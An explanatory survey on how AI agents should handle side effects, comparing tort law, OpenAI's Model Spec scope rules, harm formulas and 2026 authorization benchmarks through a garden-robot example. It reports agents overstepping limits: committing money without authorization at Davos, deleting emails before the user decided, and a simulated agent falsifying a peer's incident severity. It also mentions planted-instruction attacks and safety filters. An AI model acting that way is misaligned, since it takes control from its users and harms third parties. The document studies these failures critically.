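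Nuisance covers interference with the use and enjoyment of land. According to the American Bar Association's *Elements of Trespass Claim*, courts commonly treat noise, odor and light as nuisances because they do not take away exclusive possession. For intentional conduct, the interference generally has to be unreasonable, so a robot may run its motor at noon but perhaps not all night. This requirement is roughly how the law avoids the difficulty Railton and Sobel raised about pollution. People do not need a neighbor's consent for every sound and smell, but they may not impose too much of either. The line between nuisance and trespass is not always clear, and some jurisdictions allow trespass claims for airborne particles.

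Under strict liability, people pay for the damage they cause even if they were careful. It traditionally covers keeping wild animals and abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. It also covers many defective products. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists defects in design, manufacture and warnings. It adds that courts sometimes judge a design by comparing it with the available alternatives, which is close to asking whether the designer was negligent.

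Consent defeats most of these claims, but only for the conduct it covers. A dinner guest who wanders upstairs and reads the host's letters has gone beyond the invitation. In negligence, the nearest equivalent is assumption of risk, under which someone who knowingly accepts a danger may lose some or all of a claim.

| Claim | What Ben has to show | Must he have lost something? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
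| Trespass to land | Intentional entry without permission | No | The robot crosses his lawn |
| Trespass to chattels | Intentional interference with his goods | Yes, unless someone took them away | The robot scratches his car |
| Negligence | A careless act or omission that caused damage | Yes | The robot knocks over his pot |
| Nuisance | Unreasonable interference with his use of his land | Yes, at least some comfort or use | The motor runs all night |
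| Strict liability | Damage from an abnormal danger or a defective product | Yes | A faulty battery explodes |

### Losing customers

No entry in the table gives Ben a claim if Ana's new shop takes his customers. English judges reached this result as early as 1410, when two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a newcomer who had opened a rival school. The schoolmasters had charged 40 pence a quarter and could now charge only 12. The judges accepted that they had lost money but held that they had no claim. Lawyers still call this *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a legal injury.

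Courts have a good reason for this rule besides tradition. Other people's gains mostly offset Ben's loss, since his former customers prefer Ana's prices or goods. If Ana had to compensate him, every established business could charge newcomers for competing with it.

The rule protects only competition by lawful means. As an example of wrongful interference with a business, the court in *Intel v. Hamidi* mentioned an earlier case in which a defendant had berated a cafe's customers with racist remarks. If Ana told an agent to bring in customers and it posted lies about Ben's goods, Ben would have a claim even if he lost far less than he would to honest competition. An agent told to win customers therefore has to make sure its methods are lawful, and the size of Ben's loss is of little help in judging that.

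### Ask first, or act and pay

In a 1972 paper, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed separated the question of who holds a right from the question of how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy what the right covers without the holder's agreement, but they must pay a value that a court sets. They also discussed inalienable rights, which the holder may not sell at all; for example, people may not sell themselves into slavery.

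A property rule and a liability rule can both protect the same thing. If Ana wants Ben's flowerpot for her terrace, she has to ask him and accept his answer. If her robot negligently breaks the pot, she owes him its market value, even if he would never have sold it for that price. A property rule resembles a constraint on an AI agent, and a liability rule resembles a penalty, except that Ben receives the money.

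Nozick preferred requiring permission first, partly because full compensation leaves the entire gain with whoever crosses the border. The best argument for a liability rule is that getting everyone's permission can be impractical. If the dust from Ana's digging reaches 1,000 people, she could hardly get permission from all of them, and each could hold out for a large share of what the shed is worth to her. Under a liability rule, she could dig without asking and pay those whose property the dust damaged.

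The economist Ronald Coase had explained in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) why the cost of bargaining matters. He treated the harm as reciprocal, since letting the robot cross the lawn hurts Ben and keeping it off hurts Ana. As before, the crossing is worth $100 to Ana, and keeping the robot off is worth $20 to Ben. If Ben has the right to exclude the robot, Ana will buy his permission for something between $20 and $100. If Ana has the right to cross, Ben will offer at most $20 to stop her, and she will refuse. The robot crosses in both cases, and the law determines only whether Ana pays Ben.

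This works only if bargaining is cheap. If the two of them would have to spend $90 on lawyers, a deal that creates $80 of value isn't worth making. A property rule would then keep the robot off the lawn, while a liability rule would let it cross for $20. AI agents could make bargaining easier, since the robot can message Ben in a second. That strengthens the case for asking first, though Ben still has to take the time to read the message.

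Gabison and Xian apply both ideas to AI. Under one theory, whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply is liable. That is often the company that provides the agent, because users may be unable to find or fix a defect. Providers object that they cannot predict what users will do with their agents. Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable. Ben would not be a party to that contract, so it could settle only which of them eventually bears the cost of paying him.

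### Emergencies

Property rules allow exceptions in some emergencies. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a 1908 Vermont case, a family sailing on Lake Champlain was caught in a violent storm and tied their sloop to a private dock. The dock owner's servant untied the sloop, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. The court held that necessity can justify entering someone else's land, so the family could sue the dock owner for what his servant had done.

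*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) dealt with the cost of such a rescue. A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when the wind became too strong for it to leave safely. The crew kept it tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out. The ship battered the dock all night and did $500 in damage. The court agreed that the crew had behaved prudently, but made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. It added that the shipowner would not have been liable if the storm had thrown the ship against the dock.

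Together, the cases replace a property rule with a liability rule for as long as the danger lasts. If Ana's house is on fire and the quickest way to water is through Ben's garden, her robot may cross his lawn and break his pot on the way. Ben may not block it, but Ana must compensate him for the pot. A consent rule without exceptions would forbid the crossing, while a simple comparison of gains and losses would allow it without compensating him.

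An agent that relied on necessity would have to recognize an emergency and record what it damaged so that someone could pay. Recognizing an emergency is harder, because a robot whose only goal is to finish its task could treat any delay as urgent, even though finishing a shed late is far less serious than a boat sinking.

### Harm measured from a default

Tort law leaves "harm" fairly vague, because judges and juries can apply the word case by case. Software needs a definition. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person if the agent had taken some default action. In a simplified form, the harm of an action is

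h = E[max(U(y\*) − U(y), 0)]

Here y is the actual outcome and y\* is the outcome the default action would have produced. U measures how good an outcome is for the person, and E averages over the remaining uncertainty about y\*.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. An agent that maximizes survival is indifferent between the two. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. Richens and colleagues instead have the agent maximize U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the agent's aversion to harm. For any positive λ, it picks the first treatment. The λh term has the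 same form as an impact penalty, applied to a person's losses.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent scored only on outcomes will choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in its environment, even if its designers retrain it in the new environment. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

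Whether an act counts as harm depends on the default it is compared with. Suppose Alice keeps a set of golf clubs that she might have given to Bob. Richens and colleagues take keeping them as the default, so she has not harmed him. But if she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. The two cases differ only in what Bob is entitled to. A designer who hopes to replace rights with a formula for harm may therefore still have to decide who has which rights in order to set the default. Similarly, Ben's loss of customers counts as harm if the default is that Ana opens no shop, but not if the default is that she runs her business as the law allows.

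Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it leaves them below that level and causes a worse outcome than some alternative would have. Suppose the robot breaks Ben's pot a moment before a falling branch would have broken it. Under the simple version of Richens's formula, the robot did no harm, because the pot would have broken anyway. Beckers and colleagues use a test for causation that can hold other facts fixed, in this case that the branch did not break the pot, so they conclude that the robot harmed Ben. Richens and colleagues can get the same answer with a more complicated version of their formula, which ignores the effect of the robot's action on the branch.

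Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to an autonomous car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The driver would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence. The driver's well-being is then 0.5, compared with 0 for a collision and 1 for no injury. If the default well-being is 1, the car harmed the driver, though the manufacturer can reply that a collision would have been worse. If the default is 0.5, there was no harm. The driver may also insist that he would have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. The definition identifies exactly what the two sides disagree about but does not resolve it.

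Each team has found counterexamples to the other's definition. In one case against Richens's formula, a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction to the drug. Following the guidelines seems the natural default, and with that default the formula implies that the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default for that question should be no treatment. In their counterexample to the rival definition, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer stays on the bank, and another will if the officer swims out. Under that definition, the officer harmed the soldier by staying, although the soldier would have died either way.

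*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly defines harm by comparison with a default decision. It uses an AI system's behaviour to bound how much harm the system believes its choices will cause.

### Legal standards for AI agents

Courts judge a person's care by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a counterpart for the developers of AI agents, the Reasonable Agent Standard. It has four requirements:

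- Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and obtains confirmation. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves substantial money or has legal consequences.
- When people may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long or sensitive tasks, the agent checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
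- Whoever controls the records keeps tamper-evident logs of instructions, tool calls and approvals.

In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's view, the man had not authorized the sponsorship, even though it served a goal he had authorized. The standard would have required the agent to wake him, or at least to wait.

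The case also raises the question of who should pay. Someone who hires an independent contractor sets the goal but lets the contractor choose the method, and generally isn't liable for that choice. Yao thinks most users of agents are in this position, so a developer who let an agent commit money without a spending cap may be liable. If the agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable. Gabison and Xian assume instead that the principal has enough control to be liable as an employer would be. They add that a principal can be negligent in choosing or supervising an agent. If the robot broke Ben's pot on its way to the road, Yao's approach would favor holding the developer liable, while theirs would favor holding Ana liable. Ben may not care which of them pays, but Ana will probably watch the robot more closely if she has to. In California, neither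 could avoid liability just by arguing that the robot acted autonomously, because a recent statute bars that defense.

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is more useful for working out what an instruction covers. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that an agent's authority includes whatever it reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. If you ask a human agent to send a document by overnight mail for at most $100, the agent may choose the courier. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. By the same reasoning, Ana's instruction to clear the ground for a shed lets the robot pull up weeds she never mentioned. Whether the instruction also covers removing the pear tree depends on what the robot could reasonably conclude from where the tree stands and what she said.

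Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have neglected two other parts of agency law. One is loyalty to the principal. A shopping agent breaches it by choosing a $450 offer over a $425 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The other is disclosure. Third parties need to know whom an agent acts for before deciding whether to deal with it. If a robot asks to cross Ben's lawn, he may want to know whether Ana sent it.

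A principal cannot authorize what the law forbids. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues used this principle to propose law-following AI. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes it, an agent should refuse illegal actions even when they would serve its principal. A law-following robot would therefore refuse to take Ben's pot even if Ana insisted. O'Keefe and colleagues base the proposal on the long-standing rule that human agents must obey the law, which stops principals from profiting by pushing harms onto others.

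### Can an agent follow rules written for people and courts?

One objection to using tort law here is that it mostly decides who pays after something has gone wrong, while an agent has to decide what to do beforehand. The threat of having to pay also deters software less. Riedl and Desai note that human agents who misbehave face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents do not. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on human concepts, such as intent, that are hard to apply to AI systems.

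Desai and Riedl (2026) reply in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the law does not have to influence software the way it influences people. They treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and leave it to engineers to build systems that satisfy it. Part of their solution relies on the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. For example, a payment service can refuse any purchase above the user's limit without needing a threat of punishment. Kolt (2026) likewise observes in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whether or not the law recognizes them as persons.

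The reply is strongest for trespass. A boundary and a permission both exist before the robot moves, and trespass requires so little intent that nobody has to decide whether a robot has a mind. It is enough to show that the robot steered onto the lawn rather than sliding there.

Negligence is harder to turn into instructions, but it can be done. Courts judge a breach by what someone could foresee at the time, so the robot can apply Hand's formula before it picks up the logs. Causation and damage matter only for deciding whether Ben can sue, so the robot should ignore them and move the pot even if it would not have hit it. The weak point is that the robot has to estimate the numbers. With a burden of 2 and a loss of 50, care is due if the risk is above 4%. A robot that estimates 3% will leave the pot alone, and a jury that later decides on 5% will call this negligent. Nuisance gives an agent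 even less guidance, because what counts as reasonable depends on the neighborhood as well as the noise.

A designer could also mistake damages for the price of permission to break the pot. If the robot only loses 50 points of reward for breaking it, the robot will break it on purpose whenever doing so gains more than 50. Courts do not accept payment as permission for deliberate destruction. They can order people to stop, and sometimes award extra damages as punishment. The robot should therefore take reasonable care not to break the pot, and never break it deliberately except in an emergency.

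Yao's standard avoids much of this by making the agent stop and ask before it does anything risky. But it asks the user, Ana, who cannot consent on Ben's behalf. The standard therefore also needs something like the law-following rule, so that the robot refuses some requests even after she confirms them. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard in practice, and that users may get into the habit of approving everything.

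The objection about scale is the hardest to answer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that actions that are harmless when people take them may be harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or in vast numbers. Courts have already faced a version of this problem in two cases described in *Intel v. Hamidi*, where they ruled against companies whose programs had collected data from other companies' public websites. Those courts relied partly on what might happen to the websites' computers if many others did the same. A judge can consider this after hearing evidence from both sides, but a single agent may not know how many others are sending the same request. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* accepts that better engineering may not be enough and that legislators may have to amend the law.

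## Using both tests, and where the answers differ

Consent and impact tests miss different side effects. An impact measure gives no weight to Ben's refusal, so the robot may carry his flowerpot into Ana's garage, while a consent rule doesn't cover a pond that nobody owns. An obvious response is to make an agent pass both tests. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) suggested something close to this. Its agent estimates how an action affects someone else by calculating the reward it would get in their place, and the paper calls such methods a likely complement to minimizing impact in general. OpenAI now asks its commercial models to respect limits on both permission and impact.

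### A scope, and restraint within it

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version has two neighboring rules for agents. One requires the assistant to stay within a scope of autonomy that it shares with the user, and the other requires it to minimize side effects within that scope, especially irreversible ones.

The scope defines which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or reading data) and when the assistant must stop and ask. Sometimes the product sets the scope in advance, as when a user turns on automatic edits in a coding app. For larger tasks, the assistant proposes a scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved account. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes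 nonstop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether that is right.

OpenAI wants the platform to be able to check and enforce the scope, so it recommends a partly structured record. For the garden robot, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Saw, spade, cart |
| Tool constraints | Use the saw only on the apple tree |
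| Maximum cost | $200 |
| Latest time | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| Additional details | Stack the logs by the road |

Software can easily compare a payment with the maximum cost. It will find the free text in the last row harder to enforce.

Every scope also needs a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. If Ana goes on vacation and forgets about the robot, it stops on Friday instead of working in her garden all month. Any agents the assistant delegates to must work under the same scope and obey the same requests to stop. Hacking, deception and acquiring resources are off limits unless the instructions explicitly authorize them.

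The assistant may not leave the scope even when doing so would help the user. If the London agent finds a much better itinerary for $4,100, it has to ask first. OpenAI also doesn't want the assistant to ask about every trivial step, because the user may get used to confirming everything.

The two rules prevent different mistakes. Suppose a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The scope rule permits both actions because the user requested them. The side-effects rule leads the assistant to offer a list of the newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails so that the user can get them back. By contrast, if an assistant is advising a user about a difficult peer, the scope rule forbids it from messaging that peer on its own initiative, even if the message would do no damage, because nobody authorized it.

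For irreversible steps, OpenAI suggests backups, trial runs and a clear log of the assistant's actions. It also prefers changes the assistant can undo to changes the user would have to undo.

Ben gets much less protection than Ana. The side-effects rule favors methods that cause little disruption to non-users as well as users, but Ben has no say in the scope. If Ana adds "cross Ben's lawn" to the record, crossing it is within the robot's scope. OpenAI's other rules may still stop the robot, since some forbid breaking the law or causing direct physical harm, but they would protect Ben without anyone asking him what he wants.

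A newer version may have weakened his position. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced it on October 29, 2026, with the guidance reorganized around five values. In the 2025 version, both rules were at "root" level, which neither developers nor users could override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a changelog entry that moves the side-effects rule down to "user" level, where a user's explicit instruction overrides it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an AI model, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. That seems right for Ana's pear tree, which she could always have included in the scope. It is less convincing for Ben, because if Ana can waive the whole rule, she can also waive the consideration it gives to other people.

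The new version keeps one part of the rule at root level, which requires the assistant to treat its side effects as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes another example from the new version, in which an agent that automatically pays bills asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The agent has standing permission to pay, but it should not assume that this covers a new account. These rules describe OpenAI's aims, and the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them.

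### Adding other people to the reward

A designer could protect Ben more directly by making his losses count in the robot's own calculations. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this by giving an agent extra reward for leaving the world in a state that suits others. In the simplest version, and ignoring discounting, an agent that finishes its task in state s receives an extra

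α · Σ P(V) · V(s)

Each value function V gives the total reward that someone could still expect to collect from s. The agent does not know exactly what other people want, so it assigns a probability P(V) to each of several value functions. The "caring coefficient" α sets how much weight others get.

Without discounting, the basic future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues is a special case in which every V is the agent's own. Using other people's value functions solves the problem of the flowerpot in Ana's garage, because Ben can't plant anything in it there, so his value falls.

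Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in Craft World, a gridworld in which agents collect materials and build things. In one test, two agents worked at the same time, and each needed the only key to the factory. The first agent received a share α of the second agent's reward in addition to its own.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
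|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α exceeds 1/90. Very little consideration for the second agent therefore prevents most of the damage. When α exceeds 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which leaves their total unchanged.

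Caring can also lead an agent to do things that nobody asked for. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden belonging to the second, who loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. If the first agent gives the second a weight (α) of 0, it takes the shortcut, and if the weight is 1, it goes around. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to go around too. By its calculation this is worthwhile, because the second agent's loss of 20 counts as 200. But the second agent never asked for a fence and the third never agreed to the detour, so an agent confined to an agreed scope could not have built it.

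The loss of 20 points also doesn't depend on who owns the garden. The agent would behave the same way if the garden belonged to someone else and the second agent merely hated seeing people walk on it. If Ben sleeps through the robot's visit and never finds out, his expected rewards may not change, in which case the robot has no reason to stay off his lawn.

The formula so far rewards the agent for helping people as well as for not hurting them. To discourage only harm, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. In their example, several agents want to play with a doll. Under the original formula, the first agent leaves the doll closer to most of the others, but with this change it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would put it farther from one of them.

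Under the new formula, an agent can still make up for harm with favors. Suppose the robot breaks Ben's pot, a loss of 5 to him, and trims his hedge, a gain of 5. The gain cancels the loss, so the robot receives no penalty. Ben might have refused that trade, but the formula doesn't require the robot to ask him first.

The larger difficulty is finding out what the value functions are, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave to others. People's rewards may also be on very different scales, so the agent could favor whoever's losses are numerically larger. In some cases the agent has an incentive never to finish, because it receives the penalty for other people's losses only at the end.

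### Harm measured from the starting state

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, are concerned with agents that damage whoever deployed them. They call this person or organization the owner, meaning the owner of the agent, so in the garden it is Ana and not Ben. The owner has a set of resources, a trust boundary that marks out whom the agent may deal with, and a utility function U. A sequence of actions causes owner-harm if

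U(s′) < U(s₀)

and at least one of the actions was a cause of the change from the starting state s₀ to the final state s′. Zhang and Jiang list eight kinds of owner-harm, including leaked passwords, destroyed data and "unauthorized autonomy", in which an agent takes a consequential step without the confirmation it needed. Their example of the last is an Air Canada chatbot that committed the airline to refund terms it had not authorized.

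Zhang and Jiang have a good argument for giving safety systems information about ownership. Forwarding an email to a certain outside address may be routine for one company and a serious leak for another, and a filter that checks only the action cannot distinguish the two. Their safety system caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, a benchmark of crimes such as harassment and cybercrime, but stopped only 4 of the 27 planted-instruction attacks in AgentDojo. A general language model detected similar shares of both, 62.7% and 59.3%, so Zhang and Jiang attribute the gap mainly to their system's rules being too closely tied to particular tools.

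The formula for harm, however, uses neither the resources nor the trust boundary. It compares only the owner's utility before and after, and the starting state is a poor baseline for this. Consider three cases from Ana's garden:

- *A rescue.* Ana has two trees worth 10 each, and a disease in one of them will soon kill both. The robot fells the sick tree and saves the other. Her utility falls from 20 to 10 because of what the robot did, so this is owner-harm, though without the robot she would have had nothing.
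- *A spoiled harvest.* Ana's pears are worth 10 now and would be worth 30 when ripe. The robot carelessly destroys half of them, and she ends up with 15. That is more than 10, so there is no owner-harm, though the robot cost her 15.
- *A successful job.* The robot builds a shed worth 100 to Ana and destroys a tree worth 60 to her. She is better off by 40, so again there is no owner-harm.

Richens and colleagues compare the outcome with what a default action would have produced. If the default were to leave the trees alone, this comparison would give the right answers for the rescue and the harvest. It would still miss the damage to the tree when the job succeeds, unless the designer scored the tree separately from the shed. This is a serious gap because the side effects problem is about damage that accompanies a successful job.

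The definition also excludes some breaches of permission. If an agent overspends its budget on something that Ana turns out to love, it has exceeded its authority without causing owner-harm. OpenAI's scope rule, which allows no exceptions for the user's benefit, covers this case. Zhang and Jiang deliberately leave out third parties because they think existing benchmarks already concentrate on them. Ben's flowerpot therefore matters under their definition only if Ana cares about it or has to pay for it.

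### What a large enough reward can buy

Caring coefficients and impact measures both work as penalties, so a large enough reward outweighs them. Suppose the penalty for taking a shortcut across Ben's lawn is 10:

- If the shortcut gains 8, the total is 8 − 10 = −2, and the robot goes around.
- If it gains 12, the total is 12 − 10 = +2, and the robot crosses.

A hard constraint removes the shortcut from the robot's options. The robot then goes around whether the shortcut would gain 12 or 12 million.

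Balogh examines this difference in a simulated world where people ask an agent for water while it is busy with its own task. The agent learns to score each action from 0 to 1 for how acceptable it is to the people it affects, and a veto rules out any action that scores below ½. Balogh shows that the veto holds no matter how much the agent's task is worth. A "multiplicative gate", which only shrinks the reward for unacceptable actions, can fail if the task is worth enough. For example, if the gate multiplies such rewards by 0.1, an unacceptable action with a reward of 40 counts as 4, so the agent chooses an acceptable action with a reward of 5. If the reward for the unacceptable action rises to 60, it counts as 6, and the agent chooses that action instead.

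A fixed penalty can work as a veto if it is larger than the most the agent could gain by incurring it. If no shortcut gains the robot more than 12, a penalty of 13 keeps it off the lawn. But the designer has to know the largest possible gain, which may change when someone gives the robot a more valuable job. Turner and colleagues warn developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. They add that a penalty may make an agent worse at its main task, which tempts companies to cut corners to stay competitive. A company can easily do this by reducing the penalty's weight, because it can still say that its agent has a penalty.

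One difficulty with a constraint is that every available action may violate it. Balogh's veto then permits only the actions with the highest score, so the agent does the least unacceptable thing it can. The scores also have to reflect future effects. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain before the deadline, the agent could use one step for its own task without hurting anyone immediately, but it would then not have time to fetch and deliver clean water. The veto therefore permits only replacing the water.

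An owner's right is an unusual constraint because one person can remove it at will. The robot's gains, however large, can't justify crossing Ben's lawn, but Ben can allow it. OpenAI's scope rule works the same way. The assistant may not exceed the scope to get better results, but the user can widen it.

The side-effects rule is more like a penalty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a list of considerations that the assistant should balance against finishing the task quickly and effectively. When OpenAI wrote this in March 2026, the rule was still at root level, so a user could not switch it off, but a strong enough reason could outweigh it in a particular case.

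### Six effects, four tests

A fuller combination would add Ben's consent to OpenAI's two rules. The robot could do only what Ana has authorized, and it could not use or deliberately damage anyone else's things without the owner's consent. Among the remaining plans, it would choose one that does the job with the least further loss, giving most weight to irreversible losses. The table compares this combined rule with the separate tests. It assumes there is no emergency and the designer has set the impact penalty high enough to save the pear tree but low enough to let the robot fell the apple tree.

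| Effect | Impact | Owner's consent | Tort law | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple tree felled | Allowed: the loss is permanent, but the reward for the task outweighs it | Allowed: Ana owns the tree and asked | No claim: Ana asked for it | Allowed: Ana authorized it and the task requires it |
| Pear tree felled | Forbidden: a permanent loss for a small gain | Forbidden unless "clear the ground" covers it | Depends on what the robot could reasonably take Ana to mean | Forbidden until Ana confirms: her instruction is unclear and the loss is permanent |
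| Ben's lawn crossed | Allowed: everything stays as it was | Forbidden: Ben has not agreed | A wrong: trespass to land requires no damage | Forbidden until Ben agrees |
| Ben's flowerpot broken | Forbidden: a permanent loss | Forbidden: Ben has not agreed | A wrong if deliberate or careless; otherwise Ben bears the loss | Forbidden on purpose; the robot must also take care to avoid accidents |
| Fish killed | Forbidden, if the measure looks far enough ahead | No verdict: there is no owner to ask | Usually no claim for Ben or Ana: neither owned the fish | The robot should avoid it if the cost is not too high: only the impact penalty applies |
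| Ben's customers lost | No verdict: the model leaves out his trade | Allowed: Ben does not own his customers | No claim: the competition is lawful | Allowed: it breaches nobody's rights, and the model leaves out his trade |

The combined rule gives a sensible answer in every row, but partly because the designer has already made some decisions. If the model of the world included Ben's income, an impact penalty or a caring coefficient could discourage the robot from helping Ana open a shop. The designer has to decide that losses from fair competition do not count, and neither test gives a reason for that decision.

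In the lawn and shop examples, the tests for permission and loss give opposite answers. If such cases are rare, a designer could use whichever test is easier to build and would seldom go wrong. If agents meet them every day, the choice matters a great deal, so it is important to know how often wrongs and harms coincide in practice.

The consent test depends on whose consent counts. This is simple in the table's examples because each thing has one known owner who can answer: Ana decides about the pear tree and Ben about the flowerpot. It is even simpler for OpenAI's scope, which the assistant agrees on with its user or a developer. But if Ben rents his house, shares it with a sister or has lent the pot to a friend, the robot has to work out whom to ask and what each person is entitled to allow.

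Finally, the combined rule makes a cheap flowerpot safer than a pond full of fish that nobody owns, because the pot has an owner who can refuse. A constraint protects Ben's pot, so no gain to Ana can justify smashing it. Only a penalty protects the fish, and a sufficiently valuable shed would outweigh it.

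## Do breaches of permission and harms coincide?

It matters whether an agent learns to avoid breaches of permission or harms, because either can occur without the other. In the garden example, crossing Ben's lawn without permission doesn't harm him, while Ana's shop harms him by lawfully taking customers from him. These cases are invented, so they can't show how often real agents face similar ones. Several researchers measured agents' breaches in 2026, but mostly breaches of the scope a user had set, not of other people's property rights.

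### The same breach, with and without harm

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent which of her work emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived some threads and deleted a few messages without waiting for her decision. The deleted messages are promotions, so she has lost nothing of value, and a safety test that looked only for damage would pass this agent.

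Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, is meant to catch it. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, from forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers, and turned each into an "authorization contract" with three parts:

(I, C, O)

AuthorizationBench scores whether an agent completes a task separately from whether it exceeds its authorization. Each case has a user's instruction, a list of results that would count as completing the task, and a list of actions that go beyond the instruction. In one case, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that reports the correct fix but also posts on the forum from the user's account has completed the task and exceeded its authorization.

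The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The pressures include vague instructions, tempting shortcuts and planted malicious commands. The simulated environment never blocks the actions in O, and it always leaves a permitted way to finish the task. Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in each of three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs (286 × 4 × 2 × 3).

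Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, effort and harness. The rate was nearly the same, 19.1%, among runs that completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authorization.

To find out whether harm made a difference, the researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair involve the same forbidden action, but in only one does it affect things valuable or sensitive enough to cause direct harm. Agents committed the breach in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash committed the breach clearly less often when it was harmful, in 17.9% of runs against 24.4%.

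This result describes how agents behave, not how often breaches do harm. The researchers decided in advance which tasks carried harm, and 101 of the 286 (35%) were harmless. Those tasks produced 36.6% of all breaches, about what we would expect if agents paid little attention to harm. If half the tasks had been harmless, probably about half the breaches would have been too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect scope. But if that effect were strong, the gap within the pairs should have been wider.

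Their definition of harm also includes some wrongs that can be done without anyone losing anything. One of its ten categories covers actions that break a law, a platform's policy or a widely recognized ethical norm.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, though individual models did change. The rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Agents that consulted the user before finishing committed fewer breaches.

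### Blocking every breach

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, measured harm as it happened. In one of her two simulations, two agents work as security analysts, and each must resolve one incident before a deadline. Each needs a shared slot to do this, and the slot goes to the incident with the higher severity. Both can finish with time to spare if they report severity accurately. The software lets either agent edit the other's incident, but their written assignments do not, so an agent commits a breach if it lowers the severity of its peer's incident to get the slot first.

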